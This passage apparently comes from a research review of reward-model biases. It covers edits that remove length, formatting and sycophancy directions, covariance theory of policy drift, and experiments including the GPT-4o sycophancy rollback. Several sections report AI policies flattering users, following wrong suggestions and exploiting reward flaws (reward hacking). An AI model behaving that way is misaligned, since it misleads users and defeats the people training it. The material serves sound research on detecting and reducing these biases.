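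The training pairs partly explain this. They contrast agreement with disagreement, so the direction represents agreement of any kind. A better direction would distinguish agreeing with a user who is wrong from agreeing with one who is right, but the final layer may not contain it. When Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the final activations to make this distinction, its AUC was between 0.49 and 0.77, compared with 0.81 to 1.00 for hedging.

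Models that write answers show a similar problem. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct both sides of each topic. The model agreed both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats, which is a clearer sign of sycophancy than agreeing with either claim alone. Steering from agreement towards disagreement cut this kind of agreement by 89%, but it also cut agreement with correct facts, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%. Both rates had started above 90%.

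The two kinds of agreement occupied largely different parts of the activation space, but the steering direction overlapped equally with both. Buchan concludes that researchers can sometimes detect a distinction in activations without being able to use it to control the model. Much more of the useful agreement remained here than in the reward models, perhaps because the harmful cases were mostly matters of taste and the model had learned the facts well.

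A single sycophancy slope therefore mixes a preference developers want to keep with one they want to remove. Splitting the prompts by whether the user is right doesn't separate the two after the last layer, because only normalisation makes the slope differ between answers there.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* found that, in the language models it examined, sycophantic and genuine agreement shared a direction in the early layers and then separated, with a cosine of only about 0.07 by layer 25. From layer 30 they partly realigned. If reward models follow the same pattern, the two may be easier to tell apart at an earlier layer than at the final one.

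### Suppressing formatting features

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, suppress individual features of a sparse autoencoder instead of removing a mean difference. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in markdown and then strip out the markup without changing the words. They ran both versions through a reward model and ranked the features by how consistently they were more active on the markdown version, dividing each feature's average increase by its variability. While the reward model scores an answer, their method sets the top ten features to zero and rebuilds the activations from the rest.

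Most of the leading formatting features were in layers 1 to 3, and many responded to visible symbols such as the double asterisks that mark bold type. Fein and colleagues' directions, by contrast, come from the final layer.

Averaged over six reward models, accuracy on RM-Bench changed as follows. The rows differ in which answer has the richer style.

| RM-Bench comparison | Before | After | Change (points) |
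|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: correct answer richer | 88.1% | 83.0% | −5.1 |
| Normal: same style | 74.1% | 73.1% | −1.0 |
| Hard: incorrect answer richer | 46.2% | 53.5% | +7.3 |

The fall on easy comparisons is a sign that the method worked, because formatting had been helping the models get some of them right. The advantage of the richer style (the difference between the easy and hard rows) shrank from about 42 points to 30. Some of the remaining 30 points probably come from length and detail, which RM-Bench varies along with markdown.

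Rebuilding the activations introduces its own error, because the autoencoders came from the base language model rather than the reward models. Rebuilding them with every feature kept would show how much of the change in accuracy comes from this error.

Sun and colleagues argue that sparse features are necessary, because subtracting the mean difference between markdown and plain activations reduced overall accuracy to between 48% and 60%. But they probably subtracted too much. They removed the full difference from every answer at each layer they edited. The residual stream carries each subtraction forward, so the later ones remove much of the same difference again. On one Skywork model, accuracy fell to 20.8% on easy comparisons and rose to 81.5% on hard ones, so the preference for rich style had reversed. Projecting out the direction at a single layer would be a fairer comparison with sparse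 features.

Features found in the Skywork model also affected other reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B, but in different ways. In the Tulu reward model, suppressing them raised hard accuracy from 33.9% to 62.3% and lowered easy accuracy from 91.9% to 54.2%. The models share a representation of formatting, but the amount of reward that depends on it differs, so finding a feature is not enough to measure a model's bias.

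The method may also work for concepts other than formatting. On 200 maths and coding pairs, adding phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers lowered a Skywork model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, a difference of only nine pairs. Suppressing politeness features raised it to 66.0%.

### Learning which directions to edit

In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edit only the reward head and cover seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. They train a sparse autoencoder on the differences between preferred and rejected answers and reserve one of its coordinates for each attribute. The length coordinate, for example, must follow natural differences in word count and move in the right direction when a model rewrites an answer to be longer or shorter. Every attribute except hedging has such rewrites. Another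 coordinate absorbs the changes common to all the rewrites, which serves much the same purpose as RATE's second rewrite.

The method then calculates the covariance $C$ between the hidden states of ordinary answers and each attribute's coordinate, and edits the reward head along it:

$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^\top C}{C^\top C}\,C$$

This is the same projection as before, with $C$ scaled to length one and $\lambda$ as the strength. At $\lambda = 1$, the new score has no linear correlation with the coordinate on the training answers. For each attribute, the researchers choose the strength that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out comparisons by more than 2 points. For a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes by how strongly they affect the scores, without using data on which answers people preferred, and applies either one edit or up to four.

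The table gives average accuracy over five reward models. The retraining column is a baseline that fine-tunes the models on augmented comparisons.

| Benchmark | Original | Retraining | One edit | Up to four edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard comparisons | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.7% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 48.5% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.0% | 73.9% |

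The gains are large for an edit that takes so little compute, but two of the benchmarks contain only cases in which the bias leads to the wrong choice. Arena-StyleConflict consists of 1,000 pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer and the other was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much markdown. A grader that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%. The 2-point limit on lost accuracy is better evidence that the grader kept its useful judgement. Reporting results on RM-Bench's easy comparisons too, as Sun and colleagues do, would show how much accuracy the edits lose when the longer or better-formatted answer is the right choice.

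The choice of direction made a large difference. When Liu, Miao and colleagues replaced the covariance with the vector the autoencoder uses to represent an attribute, the gains from one edit shrank to about half a point on each benchmark. The covariance includes everything that tends to accompany the attribute in ordinary answers. This makes it more effective against a bias, but also more likely to remove deserved credit, because some of those accompanying features may be merits.

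The sycophancy edit shows how broad these directions are. When applied alone to every dataset, it improved accuracy by an average of 5.0 points on Arena-StyleConflict, which tests length and formatting, but by only 1.8 points on JudgeBiasBench, which includes sycophancy. For one Skywork model, the method also ranked sycophancy as the most important attribute on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the answers differ in style and correctness. A benchmark improvement therefore doesn't confirm that a direction represents the concept it's named after.

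### How much of a bias lies along one direction

The most direct estimate of how much of a bias runs along one direction is the share of an edit's effect that disappears when that direction is removed, as in the table for padding. This estimate applies only to that kind of edit and that direction. If some of the bias remains, it may run along other directions, or the researchers may have estimated the direction badly.

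As a second estimate, Fein and colleagues trained a classifier to tell padded from concise solutions by their activations, removed the direction it used, and trained another to see how well the two classes could still be separated. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the AUC fell from 0.999 to 0.587, so one direction held nearly all the linear information about padding. Yet removing the mean-difference direction had eliminated only 27% of that model's penalty. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the AUC was still 0.770, but removing the mean-difference direction had eliminated 75% of the penalty. The two methods use slightly different directions, which may explain some of the mismatch. Still, the results suggest that the amount of information a model holds about a concept is a poor predictor of how much the concept affects its score.

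Removing some biases seems to require several directions. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) studies flawed answers that a reward model scores above sound ones of similar length, including legal answers stripped of their caveats. For each reward model, it selects the three or four kinds of flaw that the model handled worst, builds a direction for each from pairs where the flawed answer scored higher, and removes all of these directions from the reward head. Accuracy on those flaws rose by 15 to 36 points across eight reward models, while accuracy on the other flaws changed by between −1.9 and +4.4 points.

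The best strength was above 1 for all eight models and reached 2.5 for one of them. At 2.5, the edited head penalises these directions 1.5 times as strongly as the original rewarded them, so the edit reverses the bias instead of removing it. The extra strength may compensate for parts of the bias that lie outside the chosen directions. High strengths could also score well because the flawed answer in this benchmark is always wrong, so a grader can hardly penalise it too much.

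Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful removal, an overcorrection and a shift of the bias onto a related feature can produce identical results on a fixed set of test answers. Better benchmarks would not solve this problem, because it affects every score computed from those answers, including ranking accuracy, even if the researchers know the true reward. The differences appear only once a policy starts training on the edited reward and produces new answers.

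## Which property of a reward moves a policy

A grader can lower a text's score every time an edit adds an attribute, yet a policy trained on that grader's scores may still show the attribute more often. Theorems by Shapira and colleagues explain this by expressing policy drift in terms of the base policy's own answers and the scores those answers receive, both for reward training and for best-of-N.

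### The policy that training aims for

For a single prompt, let $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ be the probability that the base policy gives answer $y$, and let $r(y)$ be that answer's score. With the weight of the KL penalty written as $1/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the optimisation strength, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

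The solution reweights the base policy's answers by an exponential function of their scores:

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[e^{\beta r}]$$

$Z$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the base policy's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof that no other policy does as well. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

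$$r(y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log \frac{\pi_\beta(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)} + \log Z\right)$$

Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_\beta)$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is smallest when $\pi = \pi_\beta$, so no other policy scores higher.

If one answer scores a point more than another, the optimal policy multiplies its probability relative to the other by $e^\beta$, which is 2.7 at strength $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 10$. The effect of a given strength therefore depends on the scale of the scores. At strength 1, Nadaf's typical score gap for Skywork (6.4) would multiply the relative probability by about 600, and the typical gap for ArmoRM (0.08) by 1.08.

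### Drift is a covariance

Let $g(y)$ be 1 if an answer has the attribute and 0 if it lacks it. Its average under the optimal policy is $\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g\,e^{\beta r}]/Z$. Subtracting the base policy's average gives the exact drift:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}(g,\, e^{\beta r})}{Z}$$

A covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages. Here it is positive when answers with the attribute tend to have larger weights $e^{\beta r}$. It makes no difference whether the attribute itself raises the score or merely accompanies something that does.

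For a two-valued attribute, let $p$ be the share of the base policy's answers that have it. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ among those answers and $m_0$ the average among the rest. Then

$$\text{drift} = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the variance of the attribute in the base policy's answers. It is 0.25 when half the answers have the attribute, about 0.01 when 1% do, and zero when all or none do. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a policy confident in its knowledge, which almost never endorses a false claim, will hardly drift.

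A rare attribute stays rare only under moderate training pressure. Training multiplies the odds of the attribute by $m_1/m_0$, which follows from rearranging the formula. If answers with the attribute all score 0.8 and the others all score 0, training at strength 1 raises a 1% share to 2.2%, but strength 10 raises it to 97%. Rarity completely prevents this increase only if the attribute's initial probability is zero.

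### Weak optimisation and the reward gap

When $\beta$ is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, and the drift simplifies to

$$\text{drift} \approx \beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}(g, r) = \beta\, p(1-p) \times \text{reward gap}$$

The sign of the reward gap gives the direction of drift on each prompt. The overall drift across prompts is an average of the gaps weighted by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the policy flatters on that prompt. Even a large gap contributes nothing on a prompt where the policy always flatters, because the weight is zero.

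The reward gap in turn depends on the annotators' preferences. Shapira and colleagues prove that if a Bradley-Terry reward model fits these preferences perfectly, the gap equals the average log-odds, $\log(P/(1-P))$, that an annotator picks an answer with the attribute over one without it. This average can be negative even when annotators usually prefer the attribute. Suppose the attribute is agreement, and 80% of agreeing answers beat a correction 70% of the time, while the other 20% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Annotators then choose agreement in 56% of comparisons, but the reward gap is −0.24 because log-odds give near-certain losses much more weight than narrow wins.

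Shapira and colleagues found a positive gap for agreement on about 30% to 40% of prompts where the user holds a false belief. The sign of the gap predicted the direction of drift in their best-of-N experiment. They produced the agreeing and correcting answers with two different system prompts, so some of the gap may come from style.

### Best-of-N selection

For best-of-N, let $U(y)$ be the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than $y$. An answer wins if the other $N-1$ all score no higher, which has probability $U(y)^{N-1}$, and any of the $N$ draws can be the winner. The drift is

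$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}(g,\, U^{N-1})$$

Only the order of the scores matters, so multiplying them all by ten changes nothing. The proof assumes that no two answers tie. For tied scores, *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) calculates the probability that the highest-scoring of $N$ answers has a given score as $F^N - (F^-)^N$, where $F$ is the share of answers at or below that score and $F^-$ is the share strictly below it.

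*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, under its assumptions, best-of-N comes close to the optimal KL-constrained policy in the limit. A common formula gives the KL divergence of best-of-N from the base policy as $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is 0.19 for N = 2 and 4.5 for N = 256. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the exact divergence can be very different from what this formula gives.

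### What each measurement contributes

A simple linear model, which is proposed here and is not part of the published theory, connects these theorems to the measurements:

$$r = a \times \text{attribute} + b \times \text{quality}$$

Here $a$ is the attribute's own effect on the score, and $b$ is the effect of everything that makes an answer better. The covariance that drives weak optimisation then splits into two parts:

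$$\mathrm{Cov}(\text{attribute}, r) = a\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{attribute}) + b\,\mathrm{Cov}(\text{attribute}, \text{quality})$$

A clean text edit changes the attribute but not the quality, so it estimates $a$. A clean steering slope multiplied by the natural dose estimates the part of $a$ that the concept direction carries. If the edit effect is −0.2 and the slope times the natural dose is −0.1, the direction carries half of the effect. Neither measurement includes the second term, which depends on which answers the base policy writes.

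Scoring the base policy's ordinary answers gives the total. Confounding makes this a poor estimate of $a$, but a forecast of drift needs the confounded total. For a two-valued attribute, dividing the total by the variance gives

$$\text{reward gap} = a + b \times \text{quality gap}$$

where the quality gap is the average quality of answers with the attribute minus the average quality of those without it.

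Suppose $a = -0.2$, $b = 1$, and half of the base policy's answers have the attribute. In the first case, answers with the attribute have quality 1 and answers without it have quality 0. In the second, quality is independent of the attribute, and half of the answers in each group have quality 1.

| | Quality accompanies the attribute | Quality is independent |
|---|---|---|
| Edit effect ($a$) | −0.2 | −0.2 |
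| $a$ × variance | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| $b$ × covariance with quality | +0.25 | 0 |
| Reward gap | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Share after training at strength 1 | 69% | 45% |
| Share after best-of-2 | 75% | 37.5% |

The grader and its edit effects are the same in both columns, but the attribute becomes more common in one and less common in the other. In the first column, the odds of the attribute rise from 1 to $e^{0.8} = 2.23$, a share of 69%, compared with the 70% predicted by the weak-optimisation formula. In this model, the direction changes at a quality gap of 0.2, where the extra quality exactly offsets the penalty.

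Strength 1 is mild in this example. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the KL divergence as the strength times the new average score, minus $\log Z$. This is 0.07 in the first column, about half the exact value of 0.13 for best-of-2. In the second column, best-of-2 lowers the share to 37.5% however small the penalty is, because the penalty only has to break ties between answers of equal quality. Real scores vary more finely, so a tiny penalty would have a tiny effect.

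The Pearson correlation does not measure the size of this effect, because it is exactly 1 in the first column and would still be 1 if the reward gap were 0.001 instead of 0.8.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) studies the case where $a$ is zero. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, the reward depended only on each answer's hidden quality. A trait that did not affect the reward became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative.

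They then trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with another person's suggested answer in each prompt. The reward depended only on correctness, so changing whether an answer matched the suggestion, with correctness fixed, would not have changed the reward. Yet some policies learned to follow almost every suggestion, even wrong ones. This happened in one of three runs when the suggestions were right 50% of the time, in two of three when they were right 75% or 90% of the time, and in none when they were right 10% or 25%. The pattern makes sense if the questions have four options, as the printed example does, because following a suggestion then beats guessing only if it is right more than 25% of the time. The differences between runs show that the covariance doesn't determine the outcome when a policy can raise its reward in two ways, here by learning arithmetic or by copying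 suggestions.

The weak-optimisation formula is linear in the reward, so it also gives the effect of changing a reward model. If every score changes by $\Delta r$, the drift changes by about $\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(g, \Delta r)$. Applying this to the removal of a concept direction $p$ is another calculation made here. Without normalisation, removal at strength $\alpha$ changes the score by $-\alpha s\,(p^\top h)$, where $s$ is the steering slope, so the drift changes by about

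$$-\alpha\beta s\,\mathrm{Cov}(g,\, p^\top h)$$

Suppose the slope is 2, half of the answers flatter the user, and the flattering ones lie 0.3 units further along the direction on average. The covariance is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. Multiplying it by the slope gives 0.15, so full removal should lower the share of flattering answers by about 15 percentage points at strength 1. If the policy's answers barely differ along the direction, even a steep slope has little effect.

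In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts from covariances with forecasts from text edits. They retrained a reward model to give more or less credit for headers, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. Before training six policies further on the altered versions, they scored 16 answers to each of 200 prompts. The covariance between each attribute and the change in score explained 82% of the policies' movement after 200 steps, while a forecast from deletion edits explained 50%.

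The edit forecast already accounted for correlations among the attributes the researchers could delete. It predicted changes in headers and list markers reasonably well but explained only 7% of the change in length, while the covariance explained 84%. Researchers can't delete length cleanly, and when a reward model rewarded headers more, the longer answers that contained them also scored higher.

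The deletions also show a limit of the linear model, because no single value of $a$ describes either attribute. Removing headers and bold type from answers lowered the score by 0.17 standard deviations, and removing list markers lowered it by 0.03, but removing both lowered it by 0.49.

### When the edit effect matters more

The covariance with quality is a property of the base policy's answers, and training can change it. If a policy learns to drop an attribute while keeping the quality that used to come with it, the second term shrinks and $a$ determines how the attribute changes from then on. This is more likely when training is long or when the attribute, like bold type, is easy to change on its own.

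Strong optimisation has a similar effect even in the idealised theory. In a modified version of the worked example's first case, 1% of the base policy's answers have quality 1 without the attribute and score 1.0. Another 50% have both quality 1 and the attribute and score 0.8, and the remaining 49% have neither and score 0.

| Optimisation strength | Share with the attribute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
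| 1 | 68% |
| 10 | 87% |
| 20 | 48% |
| 30 | 11% |

The edit effect gives the wrong direction at strength 10 but the right one at 30. Each extra unit of strength multiplies the odds of a 1.0 answer over a 0.8 answer by $e^{0.2}$, so the rare 1.0 answers eventually dominate. In the linear model, if the highest quality is possible both with and without the attribute, the share approaches 0% as strength grows without limit when $a$ is negative, and 100% when $a$ is positive.

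Shapira and colleagues construct a similar reversal to show that the reward gap can't determine which way the policy moves under strong optimisation. As $\beta$ grows, the averages $m_1$ and $m_0$ depend increasingly on each group's highest scores, which are hard to measure in advance. For example, a researcher who samples 16 answers to a prompt has an 85% chance of missing a kind of answer that appears 1% of the time.

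The reversal can also favour a bad attribute. If flattery usually lowers the score but one rare flattering phrase scores extremely well, strong optimisation will find that phrase. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when a reward's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward despite the KL penalty while being no more useful than the base policy. Errors are heavy-tailed when the probability of large errors falls more slowly than exponentially with their size. The reward models they tested appeared to have lighter-tailed errors.

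*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from Wang's group, suggests that edit effects become more important with longer training. The team tracked unearned reward, the part of a policy's score that two stronger reward models did not support. They deleted formatting from the answers to see how much of the growth in unearned reward disappeared. With a Qwen policy and a Qwen reward model, formatting accounted for −20% of that growth at step 100 and 35% at step 600. It made no such contribution under best-of-N from the same starting policy, even with 256 answers. Training can make the policy produce more formatting, but best-of-N can only choose among answers the starting policy already produces.

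Training barely changed sycophancy in those experiments, however. Policies followed a user's wrong suggestion about as often after training as before, because the reward models gave similar scores to answers that followed it and answers that didn't. The theory predicts almost no drift when the reward gap is this small.

### Where real training departs from the theory

The theorem for reward training assumes that training reaches the optimal policy, but training usually stops before then. In experiments with altered reward models, Wang and colleagues cut the weight of the KL penalty to a quarter. The optimum would have moved about four times as far, but the number of extra headers and list markers rose only from 3.9 to 7.4 per answer. The covariance still matters before training reaches the optimum, because each small training step changes an attribute by roughly the learning rate times its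 current covariance with the reward. It is therefore safer to forecast the direction of early drift than its final size.

Training code can also change the objective. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) describes an incorrect way of computing the KL gradient that doesn't enforce the penalty, so the stated penalty strength has no effect. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) finds that one method's approximation of $\log Z$ adds an extra penalty. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, divides each score by the standard deviation of the scores for the same prompt. This gives prompts with small score differences as much influence as prompts with large ones, so the forecast should use the rescaled scores.

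Policies can change even when the reward contains no information. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews an experiment in which random rewards raised a Qwen model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points. A random reward has, on average, no covariance with any attribute. One disputed explanation is that clipping, a limit on the size of each update, strengthens behaviors the model already has. Other explanations are that the benchmark was in the model's training data, or that the gains depend on how strong the model already was.

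The theory also lets a policy adjust the probability of every answer separately, but a language model uses the same weights for all of them. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) trained 20 policies on 20 different rewards and found that the policies varied along about half as many effective directions as the rewards. Two rewards that differ only in how they treat one attribute might therefore produce similar policies.

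In real training, the policy also learns from samples, so a rare answer has no influence until the policy produces it. *SimHack* (2026) reports that a policy that seldom exploits a flaw in its reward at first may find the exploit during training and quickly come to use it more, while a policy that exploits the flaw more often at first can take longer to reach the same level. The initial frequency of a behaviour is therefore not enough to predict when it will become dominant.

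Finally, the covariance changes as the policy changes. Shapira and colleagues prove that at any strength, the rate of further drift equals the covariance under the current policy, not the original one. Soubki and colleagues use an exact version for each update, which replaces the reward with the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one. In their arithmetic experiment, this version matched the measured change to within 0.016. However, researchers can calculate it only after the update, so it can explain drift but not predict it.

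The covariance can change enough during training to reverse a forecast. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, an altered reward model initially discouraged formatting compared with the original. After 400 steps, the answers had grown much longer, and on these answers the same reward model encouraged formatting. This happened in all three policies at one penalty weight. At four times that weight, the discouragement roughly doubled instead. Wang and colleagues don't know why the sign changed, and they recommend measuring the covariance again at a checkpoint during training.

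## What happened to policies selected or trained on these rewards

Only a few experiments have measured a grader and then recorded what happened to a policy. Some selected outputs with best-of-N, and others trained the policy.

### Best-of-N and agreement with the user

Shapira and colleagues tested whether the sign of the reward gap for agreement predicts whether best-of-N increases or decreases sycophancy. They added a user's mistaken view to factual questions. In some prompts, the user suggests a wrong answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure"). In others, the user challenges an answer the model has already given ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?").

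For each prompt, they sampled 64 answers under a system prompt telling the model to support the user and 64 under one telling it to put accuracy first. For example, when a user suggested that muscle turns into fat without exercise, an agreeing answer began "Yes, you're basically right" and a correcting one began "Actually, the correct answer is No".

Three open reward models, with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers. The gap was positive on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three models and slightly higher after a challenge than after a suggestion.

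The researchers then sorted the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to a separate policy. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive gap and less sycophantic on prompts with a negative one. The gap therefore predicted the direction of the change in both groups, even though it was computed from other models' answers.

This measurement is better controlled than a correlation but less controlled than a text edit. The user's message stays the same and only the system prompt changes, but the agreeing answers may also have a more encouraging tone, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment. This makes the gap a weaker estimate of how much agreement itself raises the reward. The forecast may be no weaker, because a policy that agrees without being told to probably adopts a similar tone.

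Chance errors probably made the test harder to pass. With 64 answers in each group, the standard error of the gap is about 0.18 times the standard deviation of scores within a group, so some prompts with small gaps must have been misclassified. That would make the two sets of prompts look more alike than they are. The test considers only the gap's direction, so it doesn't show whether a larger gap led to more drift. A few prompts also have little to do with false beliefs, such as one that asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

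### Best-of-64 and length

Fein and colleagues tested whether removing a length direction changes which answers a reward model selects. They used AlpacaEval, a collection of open-ended instructions, and sampled 64 answers to each from a small Llama model. They built new directions from 293 prompts by contrasting the two longest answers to each prompt with the two shortest. For each of 512 other prompts, they measured the correlation between the answers' scores and lengths.

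The win rate in the table, adjusted for length, is how often an LLM judge preferred the answer selected after removal to the one selected before removal.

| Reward model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Win rate after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.005 | 54.4% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | +0.087 | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | +0.041 | 51.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | +0.032 | 51.7% |
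| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | 46.2% |

The average size of the correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The published results don't include the length of the selected answers, but these correlations allow a rough estimate. If scores and lengths are jointly normal, the highest-scoring of 64 answers is longer than average by about 2.34 times the correlation, in standard deviations of length. For DeBERTa that is 0.39 standard deviations before removal and 0.01 after. For Skywork-Llama-8B it is 0.31 before and 0.20 after. The correlation of 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found for their WebGPT reward model in 2023 would give 1.7.

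The padding test on maths solutions would have been a poor guide here. All three Skywork models penalised length in that test, but they tended to give longer AlpacaEval answers higher scores. The test did get the sign of the length effect right for DeBERTa and Allen AI's model. Allen AI's model is also the only one whose selected answers got worse after removal, so a correlation closer to zero doesn't guarantee that a model will select better answers.

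On GSM8K, where the selected answers could be checked for correctness, removal raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8% on 807 questions. Nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, whose accuracy rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. None of the other four models changed by more than 0.2 points.

The within-question correlations had suggested this result, at 0.297 for DeBERTa and within 0.03 of zero for the others. Knowing only that the four newer models penalise padding, one might have expected all four to improve.

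Fein and colleagues also tried a method by Huang and colleagues that corrects the overall relation between reward and length. On AlpacaEval, it cut the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, which would look like a success on its own. But the average size of the correlation within prompts rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. On GSM8K, accuracy fell to 61.2%.

Text edits can also predict the wrong direction of drift. In *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026), best-of-N amplified an attribute even though the reward models gave lower scores to responses with that attribute in matched pairs.

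### Best-of-N with an edited reward head

Liu and colleagues, who developed BiasReducer, tested policies with one of their five reward models, RM-Mistral-7B. Before any edit, this model strongly favored long, formatted answers. On Arena-StyleConflict, where people always preferred the shorter answer, it scored that answer higher only 20.3% of the time. Editing its reward head raised this to 56.1%.

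The original and edited heads then selected answers from the same pools, so any difference in the selected answers came from the edit. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each selected answer was unnecessarily verbose.

| Policy | N | Words, original head | Words, edited head | Verbose, original head | Verbose, edited head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 246 | 221 | 65% | 55% |
| Qwen3-4B | 256 | 265 | 228 | 65% | 59% |
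| Llama-3.2-3B | 16 | 263 | 225 | 70% | 57% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 256 | 267 | 225 | 74% | 62% |

The edited head chose shorter answers in every case, as its benchmark results suggested it would, and the judge rated their quality about the same or slightly higher. The results don't include the policies' answers without selection, so they show the effect of the edit but not how much the original head lengthened the answers. The paper states that the edit reduced sycophancy under best-of-N, but its best-of-N results list only quality, verbosity and word count.

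### Early evidence from training

Singhal and colleagues then trained policies with the reward models whose correlations with length they had measured. The policies' answers became longer, as the within-prompt correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 had predicted, and most of the improvement in reward came from the added length rather than from better answers of the same length. When the researchers replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, training still produced most of the improvement that ordinary RLHF had made over the starting models.

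The evidence on sycophancy from the same period is more mixed. Sharma and colleagues found that agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of human preference. They also found that some kinds of sycophancy increased during the reinforcement learning of Anthropic's Claude 2, while others did not. Sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began, so the reward can't explain all of it. Their regression weight for agreement covered both users who were right and users who were wrong, which may be one reason it could not predict each kind of sycophancy separately.

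Formatting gave a clearer result. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, in *From Lists to Emojis* (2025), gave a reward model a formatting bias by adding biased comparisons that made up less than 1% of its training data. Both best-of-N and an iterative form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model in the training loss, then produced more of the favoured formatting. The experiment shows that a policy can pick up a grader's preference for formatting. It is weaker evidence of how well a measurement would have detected an unknown bias, because the researchers already knew which bias to look for.

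Shapira and colleagues also compared a public Llama model with a version of it trained by PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and found the trained version more sycophantic. This doesn't test their forecast, because they did not train that version themselves on the reward models they had measured. Those reward models had a negative gap on most prompts, which would suggest less sycophancy after training if only the number of prompts mattered, but a few large positive gaps can outweigh many small negative ones.

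### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case outside research is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

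This explanation fits the covariance theory, since under weak optimisation the covariances of two added rewards also add. A new reward that favours agreement can change the total covariance from negative to positive, even if the old reward still penalises agreement. But OpenAI did not publish a reward gap, an edit effect or any other measurement of these rewards, so outsiders cannot check whether such a measurement would have predicted the change.

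Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's standard evaluations and its trial with a small group of users looked good. None of the evaluations it used to decide on the release measured sycophancy.

### Training on an edited reward

Liu and colleagues also trained each of their two policies twice with GRPO, once with the original head of RM-Mistral-7B and once with the edited one. Each pair of runs used the same starting policy, prompts, KL penalty and training schedule. After 80 rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 judged the answers to 100 new prompts.

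| Policy | Training reward | Words | Verbose | Sycophantic | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 274 | 53% | 6% | 4.24 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original head | 331 | 74% | 8% | 4.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited head | 285 | 58% | 4% | 4.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 301 | 66% | 6% | 3.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original head | 318 | 70% | 11% | 4.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited head | 291 | 55% | 3% | 4.01 |

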